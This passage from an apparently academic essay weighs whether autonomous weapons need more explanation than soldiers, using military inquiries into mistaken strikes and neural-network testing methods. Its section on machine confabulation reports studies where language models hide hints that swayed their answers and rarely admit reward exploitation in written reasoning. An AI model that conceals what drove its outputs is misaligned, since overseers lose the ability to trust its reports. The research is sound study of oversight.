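CNA (2018), an American organisation that analyses military operations, describes a case in which the people who fired gave mostly accurate reasons. On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar Province, Afghanistan, saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers from near there before. None of the four wore the headscarves local women usually wear, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung over his back. The soldiers' commander approved an attack in self-defence. An hour later, the district police reported that the attack had killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. The girls had been cutting grass with metal sickles, and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass in.

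Kovite uses this strike as an example of hidden influences. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and she thinks this made them overestimate the danger and see what they expected. But CNA lists those attacks among the soldiers' reasons and adds that the soldiers expected another one that day. So the influence itself was not hidden, though the soldiers might not have been able to tell whether they would still have seen a weapon after a quiet week.

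Kovite doesn't prove that the attacks had this effect. Even a calm observer on the next ridge might mistake a sickle on someone's back for a rifle. She also suggests that a well-designed algorithm would have judged the danger from longer-term data and might have noticed other signs that these were girls. It might have, but an algorithm that used headscarves to identify women would have made the same mistake as the soldiers.

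The soldiers' reasons were still useful. Even without knowing how much each sign had influenced the decision, an officer who heard them could warn the next unit that girls who gather grass there may carry it in their headscarves, and that their tools can look like weapons. CNA cites a Reuters report for the case rather than an official inquiry, so it provides no evidence about whether anyone was punished.

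### What people said before they fired

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, including 14 staff members, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016), the charity that ran it. The crew meant to hit a building about 400 metres away. Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016) identifies the intended target as an Afghan intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had reportedly occupied.

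The military inquiry was much larger than the one into the Vincennes. According to CENTCOM (2016), three generals from outside Afghanistan led it. The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including the aircrew, soldiers on the ground and people from the hospital, and collected more than 3,000 pages of documents. They concluded that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew the target was a hospital. They attributed the attack to human errors, compounded by failures of procedure and equipment, and said that fatigue and a high pace of operations also contributed.

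An exchange Kovite quotes from before the strike is more revealing than this list. Someone in the aircraft questioned whether they had the right target and asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. His reasoning assumed that the crew were looking at the right compound, which they doubted.

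Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason in a circle like this or to skip a requested reassessment. She may be right about the reassessment. But the man's inference was sound if he and the crew meant the same building, and a machine given the wrong building could make the same inference.

The exchange is good evidence because the men spoke before they knew anything had gone wrong, so they had no mistake to explain away. Radio traffic also comes fairly close to the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon recommend. It can show which possibilities people considered, though it isn't a full record of their thoughts, since people on a radio say only what others need to hear.

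CNA describes a similar attack near Basra in March 2003. Two American A-10 pilots noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that mark friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who told them there were no friendly forces nearby. They then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find, and attacked. The vehicles were British, and one soldier died and four were wounded. A pilot who said afterwards only that he had seen rockets would have described his final belief truthfully. But his exchange with the controller shows that he had also considered the right answer, and that the controller's mistake helped change his mind.

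Mistaken attacks sometimes happen because people do not pass on what they know. In February 2010, a Predator drone followed vehicles in Uruzgan Province for about three and a half hours because its crew took them for an enemy force. Analysts watching the drone's video told the crew that children were present. The analysts had no direct contact with the American ground team deciding whether to attack, and the team never learned of the children. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. Even a perfect explanation from the team's commander would have left out the most important fact, the presence of children, because he did not know it. Investigators had to find out what the analysts had reported and where the report had stopped.

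The opacity of human minds hindered investigators less in these cases than the parity objection might suggest. Much of the reasoning took place between people, who had to put part of it into words, and investigators can examine those words without relying on anyone's insight into their own thinking. An autonomous weapon selects a target without any such conversation. But human decisions lose this advantage when a single soldier fires without speaking to anyone, as a gunner on a road might.

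### Discipline and correction

The two official inquiries had very different consequences for the people involved. Fogarty found that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable, and Crist and Crowe endorsed the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* notes that Fogarty did acknowledge mistakes on board. After Kunduz, the investigators identified sixteen service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining. Eckel's (2016) *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* reports that no one faced a court martial. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some of the sixteen had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM did not consider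 this a war crime, because none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

The Kunduz case therefore supports the claim that soldiers are answerable even when an honest mistake keeps them out of prison. One officer lost his command, a penalty that cannot be applied to a machine. But CENTCOM's summary bases the discipline on what people did and which rules they broke. It does not specify how much fatigue, the procedures or the equipment each contributed, or why the man on the ground answered as he did, so an army can evidently punish people without settling such questions.

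The sanctions also did not satisfy those with the best claim to an explanation, since soldiers can answer to their command without answering to their victims. Doctors Without Borders received a two-hour briefing the day before the report came out, and said on publication that many of its questions were still unanswered after seven months. The Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry, according to Eckel. The Vincennes investigators were not independent either, since Fogarty was Crist's director of policy and plans.

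Most of the corrections changed the information people had or the checks they had to make. After Kunduz, Campbell had a list of protected sites loaded into aircraft systems before take-off, so crews would depend less on messages sent during the flight. His command also verified the coordinates of hospitals like the one in Kunduz, gave the charity a direct way to contact the command's headquarters in Afghanistan, and retrained more than 9,000 people. After the Vincennes, Crist said he would correct standing guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An operator had given Flight 655 that label as soon as it was over the water. He was following instructions, so insight into his own mind would not have helped him.

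In other words, the inquiries were better at explaining how an institution had failed than why a particular person had decided as he did. This may be partly a matter of choice, because it is easier to load a list into an aircraft than to stop a tired man from jumping to conclusions. It can also be convenient. When an official summary blames a combination of errors, procedures and equipment, it spreads the fault so widely that an outsider cannot tell how much belongs to anyone. (Bo's worry about blame disappearing in a targeting process applies to inquiries as well.)

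CNA's wider evidence suggests that armies learn more from many incidents than from one. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. After an American attack in Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians in May 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. Planners gave more thought to alternatives to heavy weapons, and units watched an area for longer to learn what normal life there looked like. The American military also gave every soldier going to Afghanistan a handbook based on past incidents. The international force harmed fewer civilians over time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. However, the strikes in Kunar and Kunduz both came after these reforms, and other changes in the war may explain part of the decline.

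Lessons learned in one part of an army also don't automatically spread to another. In 2005, American forces in Iraq introduced new guidance to reduce shootings at checkpoints and along roads. CNA found that these changes did not carry over to Afghanistan, where troops were having the same problems.

In these cases, people reported fairly accurately what they had been told, whom they had trusted and what they took the target to be. They were much worse at remembering numbers and the order of events, and they could not detect errors in the signals or messages they had received. We can't estimate an error rate from these cases, because they are all American and became known through disasters. A soldier who correctly holds his fire might explain his decision just as inaccurately, but there would be no public inquiry to examine it.

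The Vincennes is the best-known example of false testimony partly because investigators could check the crew's accounts against the ship's tapes. Few units in 1988 recorded so much. Without the tapes, investigators would have had the air tracker's vivid memory of 7,800 feet, a colleague who remembered the same figure, and little reason to doubt either of them.

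## What investigators can learn from a machine after an error

The tapes from the Vincennes let investigators check the crew's memories, but nobody could put the crew back in front of the displays, with the altitude in larger figures, to see whether they would fire again. Engineers can run this kind of test on a neural network. If they saved its weights, they can test the network exactly as it was at the moment of the strike. One test doesn't affect the next, and the network can process thousands of pictures in an afternoon.

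### Replaying one strike

Suppose the loitering munition has hit the ambulance in the snow, and its last camera frame has survived. Engineers run the frame through the same software version. They should get the scores in the munition's log (4.1 for tank, 2.0 for truck, 0.3 for bus) and the same final score of 0.87 for tank. If they don't, the frame, weights or settings differ from the ones the munition used in flight. If the scores match on a computer that works properly, a hardware fault in the munition probably didn't cause the error.

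They then change one thing at a time. When they replace the snow with grass, the raw tank score drops from 4.1 to 2.3 and the other two scores stay the same. The final formula now gives 0.53, so the munition would not have dived. When they paint over the red cross, the result rises only to 0.88, so the network was making little use of the cross. These tests establish that the snow made the difference in this strike. Even a very good experiment on gunners could not establish what made the difference in a single shot.

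The test has weaknesses. Painted grass may leave a faint edge around the vehicle, and the network might respond to that edge. Engineers can check for this by replacing the snow with different snow, which should hardly change the score if the edge has no effect. If either of two features is enough to produce the error, removing only one changes nothing. Engineers then have to remove features in combination, and 20 features have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A computer may be able to test them all, but only for features that somebody has thought to include.

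One frame doesn't show how common the fault is. For that, engineers could paste ambulances and tanks onto a thousand pictures each of snow and grass, and count how often the tank score reaches 0.85. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances that count as tanks | 31% | 1% |
| Tanks that count as tanks | 98% | 71% |

Snow adds 30 percentage points for ambulances and 27 for tanks. The table also shows that the munition misses 29 per cent of tanks on grass, a fault no inquiry would have looked for because a missed tank leaves no victims.

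### Searching the training data

The network learned to rely on snow from its training images, so engineers can look for the images responsible. One method uses the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final scores. Engineers find the training images whose lists are closest to the ambulance's, and look at what they have in common. Another method estimates how much each image contributed to the error:

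influence of image *i* ≈ **g**ᵢ · **g**

Here **g** is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the tank score for the ambulance frame, and **g**ᵢ is the direction in which training on image *i* pushed the weights. If the two directions are similar, the product is positive and the image probably helped cause the error. The estimate is rough because the weights kept changing during training.

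Suppose both methods point to 2,600 pictures of tanks from one winter exercise. Engineers can train the network again without them and check the ambulance's score. They should also train it without 2,600 randomly chosen tank pictures, in case any loss of that size would lower the score. Because training starts from random weights, they should repeat each training run several times.

Even then, there may be nothing wrong with the 2,600 pictures, which show tanks and are labelled correctly. The trouble may be that the developers had hardly any pictures of other vehicles in snow, and a search of the training data returns only the pictures it contains. Someone has to ask the developers why they collected these images and no others, so the inquiry again depends on people.

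### What has to survive

To reproduce the result, engineers need the frame exactly as the network received it, because compressing it for a video link can alter the pixels enough to change the score. They also need the weights, the threshold and the code that crops and resizes the picture. If the software combined several frames, they need all of them. Tiny rounding differences between processors can also matter if the score was very close to the threshold, such as 0.8501 against a threshold of 0.85.

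A loitering munition destroys its camera and memory when it hits. Its camera images survive only if it transmits them first, and the enemy may be jamming the link. If an army regularly installs new weights and keeps only the latest version, engineers will test a different network from the one used in the strike. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introduction for military testers, notes that many AI-enabled systems change much faster than traditional ones, and that testers rarely have access to the code and the model's parameters.

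Replay also helps less when nobody can say what the right output would have been. If a system mistook an ambulance for a tank, the error is clear. But if it weighed expected civilian deaths against military advantage, engineers could reproduce its result without learning whether it was acceptable. In his Lieber Institute article, Sullivan expects such black-box assessments to be only marginally easier to examine afterwards than at the time.

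### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Investigators have already had to explain fatal errors by a highly automated weapon. During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system attacked two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery's computer uses programmed criteria to classify each object its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

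Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

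Put simply, the computer classified an object as an anti-radiation missile if it flew like one and did not send a friendly identification code. The inquiry found that the Tornado met both conditions. The criteria for missile-like flight were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification system had most likely lost power, and the cockpit may have given no warning of this.

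*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American officials said the failure of the aircraft's identification system led to the error. The British inquiry agreed that a reply from that system would have prevented it, but also blamed the broad criteria. These accounts are compatible because a rule with two conditions doesn't apply if either one is missing. Knowing exactly how the machine reached its result therefore didn't settle which country should have acted differently.

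The British inquiry listed six other contributory factors, most of which had little to do with the computer's reasoning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Nobody had loaded an unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used. The army had also trained crews to fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

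In early April, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired, but left the computers in automatic mode. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

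The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But with the computers in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for its target with its own radar, found the F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Nathan White. Hawley says the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

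Replaying the data from one battery would have reproduced the ghost track but might not have explained it, because the interference came from another radar. Investigators would have needed synchronized recordings from both radars. No replay could have shown what the officer meant by "ready". The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" when it examined the Patriot's performance.

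The scale of the war also explains why tests had given too little warning. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Iraq fired only nine missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, yet two of the system's eleven targets were friendly aircraft. *Developing AI Trust* reports that the tests before the war used tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Even 500 flights would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of revealing an error that occurs once in 20,000 flights. After the war, an army that had recorded all the sorties could have run them through each new version of the software.

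Ding cites Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training. Ding adds that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so they tend not to investigate how a system was designed. He traces the Patriot's problems to a process in which the army got feedback from users too late to change the basic design.

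People still disagree about how much to blame the operators. *Developing AI Trust* maintains that they had the time and means to recognise both errors, while Ding thinks they had very little time or information. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. The army later began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, though Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests when events depart from the script.

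### If the Patriot had used a neural network

The British inquiry could compare the Tornado's flight with criteria that engineers had written down, and then judge the criteria too broad. A neural network has no written criteria, so investigators would have to simulate thousands of flights, varying the speed, angle of descent and identification reply, to map where the result switches from "aircraft" to "missile". They could probably still show that a reply would have saved the Tornado, but the map would be reliable only for the kinds of flight they had simulated. To narrow what the network classifies as a missile, engineers would have to retrain it and repeat the tests instead of editing a number.

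Investigators would also depend more on the manufacturer, who would hold the weights and the training data. Cooperation was already difficult with the older technology. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists trouble getting American technical data in a compatible format as one reason the Tornado inquiry was published late. The report on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear, according to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. However, a neural network would have made no difference to the missing communications equipment, the codes that nobody loaded or the misunderstood order, and much of the Tornado inquiry would have been the same.

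### Whether machines confabulate

Investigators could avoid much of this work if a machine produced a true account of its own reasons. Some language models produce text that looks like such an account, because developers train them to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Confabulation involves sincerity, which probably makes no sense for a machine, but researchers can test whether the written steps are faithful to the process that produced the answer.

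Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the written steps acknowledged the hint's role. They did in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 such cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Young also used a second method, which counted any telling phrase, such as "the professor said", as acknowledgement and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

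| What the hint consisted of | Acknowledged, by the main method | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expected | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

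The large gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because a text can mention what the professor thinks without giving it as the reason for the answer. An investigator reading a soldier's statement faces the same ambiguity. Some answers may also have changed only because the question's wording changed, and matched the suggested option by chance, which would make the models look less faithful than they were.

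Investigators would learn much less from a model's final answer alone. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the written steps but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. An inquiry would therefore need the system to have logged the whole text, since the written steps are the best evidence.

The developers' own researchers have published mixed findings. Young cites a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. (Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, perhaps because his hints were more explicit.) When Chen's group rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, the models mentioned this in their written steps less than 2 per cent of the time. Bowen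 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued that the written steps can still be very useful for spotting misbehaviour, even if they don't fully reflect the computation. Neither group gives an investigator grounds to accept a model's written reasons without checking them.

A model's written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that supports this, but also research in which models kept writing out steps long after they had reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) attributes part of the problem to parallel computation. A model asked for the square root of 144 might retrieve a memorised fact, apply a procedure and match the question to similar ones at the same time, but write down only one of these, so that its explanation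 would be true but incomplete, as a gunner's can be.

Looking inside the model is not yet an easy alternative. Earlier research had shown that language models add numbers by two routes, one exact for single digits and the other a rough estimate of the total. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested whether a language model could label the parts of such a computation automatically. Only 12 of 1,885 labels named an arithmetic mechanism, although the groups of parts scored well on standard quality measures. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trained models to describe what happens inside them and compared their descriptions with those from other models. Nisbett and Bellows tested people with much the same comparison between insiders and outsiders.

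### What carries over to a target recogniser

These language models answered questions in text and don't recognise targets. The munition's network produces no text, so Young's percentages don't estimate how often a weapon's explanation would be wrong. The psychological comparisons don't apply either, because the network has no professor to defer to or earlier answer to be consistent with.

A machine's explanation, like a soldier's, has to be checked separately from its decision. If developers added a language model to describe the munition's choices but gave it only the picture and the three scores, it would have no access to the network's calculation. It could only generate plausible reasons for seeing a tank, which is how Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves. Heat maps and the short lists that LIME produces at least depend on the network, but people have to check those too.

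Investigators can test a machine's explanation by changing its input. *Position* (2026) describes a test for language models in which researchers change the factor identified as decisive in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For the ambulance, suppose the printed explanation is "long gun" because the network's language module mistook a ladder on the roof for one. If engineers paint out the ladder and the tank score stays at 0.87, the explanation is probably wrong, though they should first check that snow alone wasn't enough to produce the same result.

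### Testing the machine and asking the soldier

Repeated tests can establish what a machine would have done if one thing had been different. Investigators can't return a soldier to the moment before he fired, but he can describe what he thought was happening. With only the recordings of the order to the Patriot launchers, investigators would have had good reason to think that the officer had ordered an attack. Because someone learned what he had meant, they could see that the word "ready" was dangerous while the computers were in automatic mode, and that the command post needed to know the mode.

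A soldier may also mention something nobody would have thought to test, as the man on the Vincennes did when he reported the military code. Engineers can vary the snow, the ladder and the red cross, but they have to think of each possibility themselves. The munition's log contains a score of 0.87 but no interpretation of where it was or what the vehicle was doing there.

After a strike by an autonomous weapon on a snowy road, investigators can ask the officer who launched it what he expected it to do in those conditions. They can then test the weapon on a thousand snowy roads to see how far its behavior differs from what he expected.

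## Whether the standard should be the same, stricter or different

The parity objection compares a munition with the gunner it replaces. Both receive an image of a vehicle and either attack it or leave it alone. But a munition is also equipment that an officer launches, and nobody accuses an army of a double standard for treating artillery shells differently from soldiers.

### Soldier, weapon or neither

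Heller defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with real soldiers, but he gives a good reason to doubt the comparison. He says the weapons only carry out targeting rules, and if so, the people who set the rules have decided to kill. The ICRC has suggested that the user's intent doesn't extend to each attack, because the user doesn't choose the vehicle, place or moment. Heller replies that armed forces have long fought this way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came close enough. Soldiers who lay down barrage fire attack an area and presume that whatever they hit there is a lawful target.

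Heller's description fits the mine better than it fits the loitering munition. People wrote the rule that the munition dives at a score of 0.85, but nobody specified how a vehicle gets that score or decided that snow should affect it. Still, he is right that the munition has no aims of its own, and that the officer who launched it meant to destroy tanks.

If the munition is simply a weapon, the law already provides for a review of it. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Wood quotes, states that develop or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Soldiers undergo no such review of their judgment. Reviewers examine a type of munition before anyone uses it, and their finding covers every copy, so they need evidence of how it behaves in general. An account of a particular strike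 would come too late.

Comparing autonomous weapons with other weapons could tighten the demand for explanation as easily as relax it. A shell can't explain why it fell short, but engineers usually can, for instance by finding that the barrel was worn or the propellant was damp. They understand most weapons much better than anyone understands a soldier. A neural network whose makers can't say what it responds to is unusually poorly understood for a weapon, so reviewers could fairly ask for extra evidence about it. Someone who argues that an autonomous munition is only a tool therefore needs further reasons to argue that it requires no more explanation than a gunner does.

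*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) argues that the choice of comparison often settles the legal question in advance. The law of weapons regulates what a weapon is and can do, while the law of combatants regulates how people behave, through training and accountability. A weapon is compatible with the duty to attack only lawful targets if people can use it in a way that distinguishes lawful targets from unlawful ones, but a combatant has to make the distinction himself. Crootof thought no autonomous weapon of the time could do this, so the same machine would be lawful if treated as a weapon but unlawful if treated as a combatant.

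Crootof observes that both sides of the debate switch between comparing autonomous weapons to soldiers and comparing them to other weapons. Campaigners for a ban treat the machines as soldiers when they argue that a robot cannot show mercy, and as weapons when they point out that states have successfully banned other weapons. Their opponents treat the machines as weapons when they argue that armies can use them lawfully, and as soldiers when they argue that a robot won't shoot out of anger or fatigue. Crootof admits doing this herself. Heller does something similar when he measures the machines against soldiers but describes them as instruments of their operators.

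Switching comparisons isn't always a mistake. Crootof gives the example of a self-driving truck, which the law might treat as a vehicle when applying speed limits and as a driver when assigning liability for a crash. But she thinks that for some questions neither comparison works. Calling the machine a weapon understates its independence, and calling it a combatant overstates it, since an operator may be able to take back full control by switching modes. Child soldiers and animals also act independently and can't be guilty of a war crime, but the ban on child soldiers exists to protect the children, and there is hardly any law on animals in combat. In a post for Just Security, an online law forum, she suggests that the closest parallel may be the dogs that armies trained in the Second World War to carry explosives under enemy tanks. She concludes that states need new law written for autonomous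 weapons. She may be right, but the people who write it will still have to decide how much explanation to require, and they will probably argue by comparison.

The example of the truck suggests treating recognition and the decision to attack separately. A gunner judges that the vehicle is a tank and that he should attack a tank on this road today. When a munition takes his place, the network does the recognising, and the officer decides in advance that tanks on this road are targets. It is fair to compare the network's recognition with the gunner's, because testers can show both the same pictures. The officer still makes the decision to attack and owes the same explanation for it as anyone who orders an attack.

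Bo would object that many states now combine people and machines by default, and she attributes the resulting errors to the whole arrangement. She quotes a report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was a man. Bo also notes that such systems rely on assumptions about behaviour, such as that someone who regularly changes his phone number may be a fighter. If that assumption gets a civilian killed, it makes little sense to ask whether the person or the machine made the mistake, because the software marked him, the officer hardly checked, and someone else had decided that changing phones was suspicious.

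Her view makes the comparison harder but not pointless. An army can still compare a unit that uses munitions with one that uses gunners if it includes the officers, briefings and procedures on both sides. Wood and colleagues similarly want debates to specify whether a system advises, recommends or acts, and how it fits into the larger arrangement. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender recommendation would not have had time to read a perfect explanation of it.

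### The case for the same standard

The best argument for holding soldiers and machines to the same standard is that a stricter standard for machines could lead to more civilian deaths. If a rule excludes a weapon because it is opaque, the army may instead send gunners, who are opaque too. If the gunners make more mistakes than the weapon would have, more civilians will die, and investigators may not get a reliable explanation of those deaths either. Anyone who wants a stricter standard for machines needs to show that this won't happen, or that the standard is justified even if it does.

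This argument is compatible with asking for all the transparency that people can easily get. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that Zerilli and colleagues accept that any decision system, human or not, should be as transparent as is feasible without too great a burden. Günther and Kasirzadeh use this concession to defend a double standard, arguing that if developers can make algorithms more transparent than people without an unreasonable burden, they already have a reason to do it.

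### Two arguments for a stricter standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh's first argument, the argument from determination, is against the claim that explanations in terms of beliefs and reasons are enough. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the automatic stability system a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. One can describe this in terms of beliefs by saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. But this leaves out the most important fact, that the designers had made the system depend heavily on one sensor. The design determines what an algorithm does, so people who want to know why it failed sometimes have to look at the design.

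Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour can need the same kind of explanation. For example, some people with a neurological disorder swear at others involuntarily, and explaining this by a desire to insult would be misleading. But neuroscientists usually can't trace a person's decision to the wiring of their brain, while engineers can at least try to trace an algorithm's output to its design. People can also redesign an algorithm far more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, and that algorithms should therefore face a stricter standard by default.

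The argument also applies well to targeting. Suppose the munition strikes the ambulance, and someone explains that it mistook the ambulance for a tank. A board might not be able to expect more than that from a gunner. But it could expect the munition's developers to add that their training images showed hardly any vehicles other than tanks in snow. The developers can learn what to change only from this second explanation. The inquiry into the Tornado shooting gave an equally deep explanation when it found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad.

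But the contrast with people is less sharp than Günther and Kasirzadeh make it. Armies also design the conditions in which soldiers decide, and their inquiries examine those conditions. The guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" was part of that design, and investigators could find it and commanders could change it without studying anyone's brain. So the argument supports a thorough examination both of how a weapon was built and of how an army trains and briefs its gunners. The examination of a weapon can still go further, because investigators cannot inspect a gunner's internal workings.

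Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, using 1,200 numbers that represent the colours of pixels. It combines these numbers into more complicated features, one of which might be

*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

Some features of this kind correspond to edges or patterns that people can recognise, but this one may correspond to nothing that anyone has a word for. If the network's answer depends on it, nobody can truthfully say that the network "believes" something about dogs, such as that they have four legs. A statement like "the answer would have changed if pixel 2 had been blue" may be true of one picture and false of the next, so it doesn't predict what the network will do. Dennett, from whom Zerilli and colleagues took the idea of explaining behaviour by beliefs, requires such explanations to make that prediction.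 A heat map might offer an approximation, but nobody could check it against a feature that nobody understands. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only explanations of the design remain, and that people have to demand these from machines even though they don't demand them from each other.

Engineers can state in words the mistake of the network that responds to snow, so it is not a proper black box, at least in this respect. A proper black box would attack one fire engine and spare another because of a combination of pixel values that has no name. An investigator could learn that the network would have spared the first fire engine without the ladder on its roof, and still be unable to predict which other fire engines it would attack.

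This account of what a machine's explanation may lack is convincing, but an explanation of the design may not fill the gap. Engineers could describe the layers, the training images and every weight, and still not know why the network attacked that fire engine. Explanations by beliefs can also be partly defended. If a network nearly always recognises tanks, people can predict most of its behaviour by supposing that it has correct "beliefs" about what is in the picture. This supposition fails only when the network errs, but investigators are mostly interested in its errors.

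Günther and Kasirzadeh say that other considerations, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque algorithm, can override the default of holding machines to the higher standard. In a footnote, they also mention a reason for a double standard that they don't develop: people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive forms of transparency, and machines don't. Even if an army could record a gunner's brain activity at every shot, it might have good reason not to. It has no comparable reason to avoid recording what happens inside a munition, although the manufacturer may object that the design is a trade secret.

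### Explanation for a purpose

A different kind of standard would be based on who needs an explanation and what they will do with it. Nobody can read an explanation while an unsupervised weapon is attacking, and Wood argues that one prepared in advance would have to cover every object the weapon might encounter, from every angle and in every light. It would be either too long to help the person who launches the weapon or so short that it left out what mattered.

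Explanations can also mislead a person who does supervise the weapon. Wood cites an example from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, in which a network produced two heat maps for one picture of a dog. One showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence for a transverse flute, yet the maps looked nearly the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would have found it reassuring because it marked sensible parts of the picture.

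Like Roff and Danks, Wood wants opaque military systems to have dedicated handlers, as dogs do. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog Buddy, and he puts Buddy on the lead when he recognises the kind that means food is nearby. He could tell a stranger that this kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know the other kinds to compare it with. An animal psychologist might be better than Wood at explaining Buddy's behaviour but worse at predicting it. Wood also worries that officials will treat explainability as a formality, and let people operate a system they hardly know because it comes with explanations.

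His proposal works better for some machines than for others. A handler can't get to know a loitering munition that destroys itself on its first attack, though what he learned from training flights with other copies would still apply. It is also hard to say how much a handler should trust his machine. Wood blames the Vincennes disaster on poor teamwork between people and machines, and quotes an author who thinks the crew had too much confidence in the Aegis system. Heller reports that other scholars think the crew had too little, because it ignored the system's information that the airliner was climbing.

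Lawyers have tried to say how much explanation is enough. According to the Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch centre for international law, weapons developers often face a trade-off. Simpler models are easier to understand but less accurate, so they lead to more errors, while more complicated models make it harder to hold users accountable. Kwik and Van Engers (2023), in *Performance or Explainability?*, derive a guideline from existing rules, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians. They conclude that the law sets a minimum for both qualities, and that performance takes priority once a weapon meets both minimums. If *P* stands for performance and *X* for explainability, an army should choose

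the model with the highest *P*, among those with *P* ≥ *P*ₘᵢₙ and *X* ≥ *X*ₘᵢₙ

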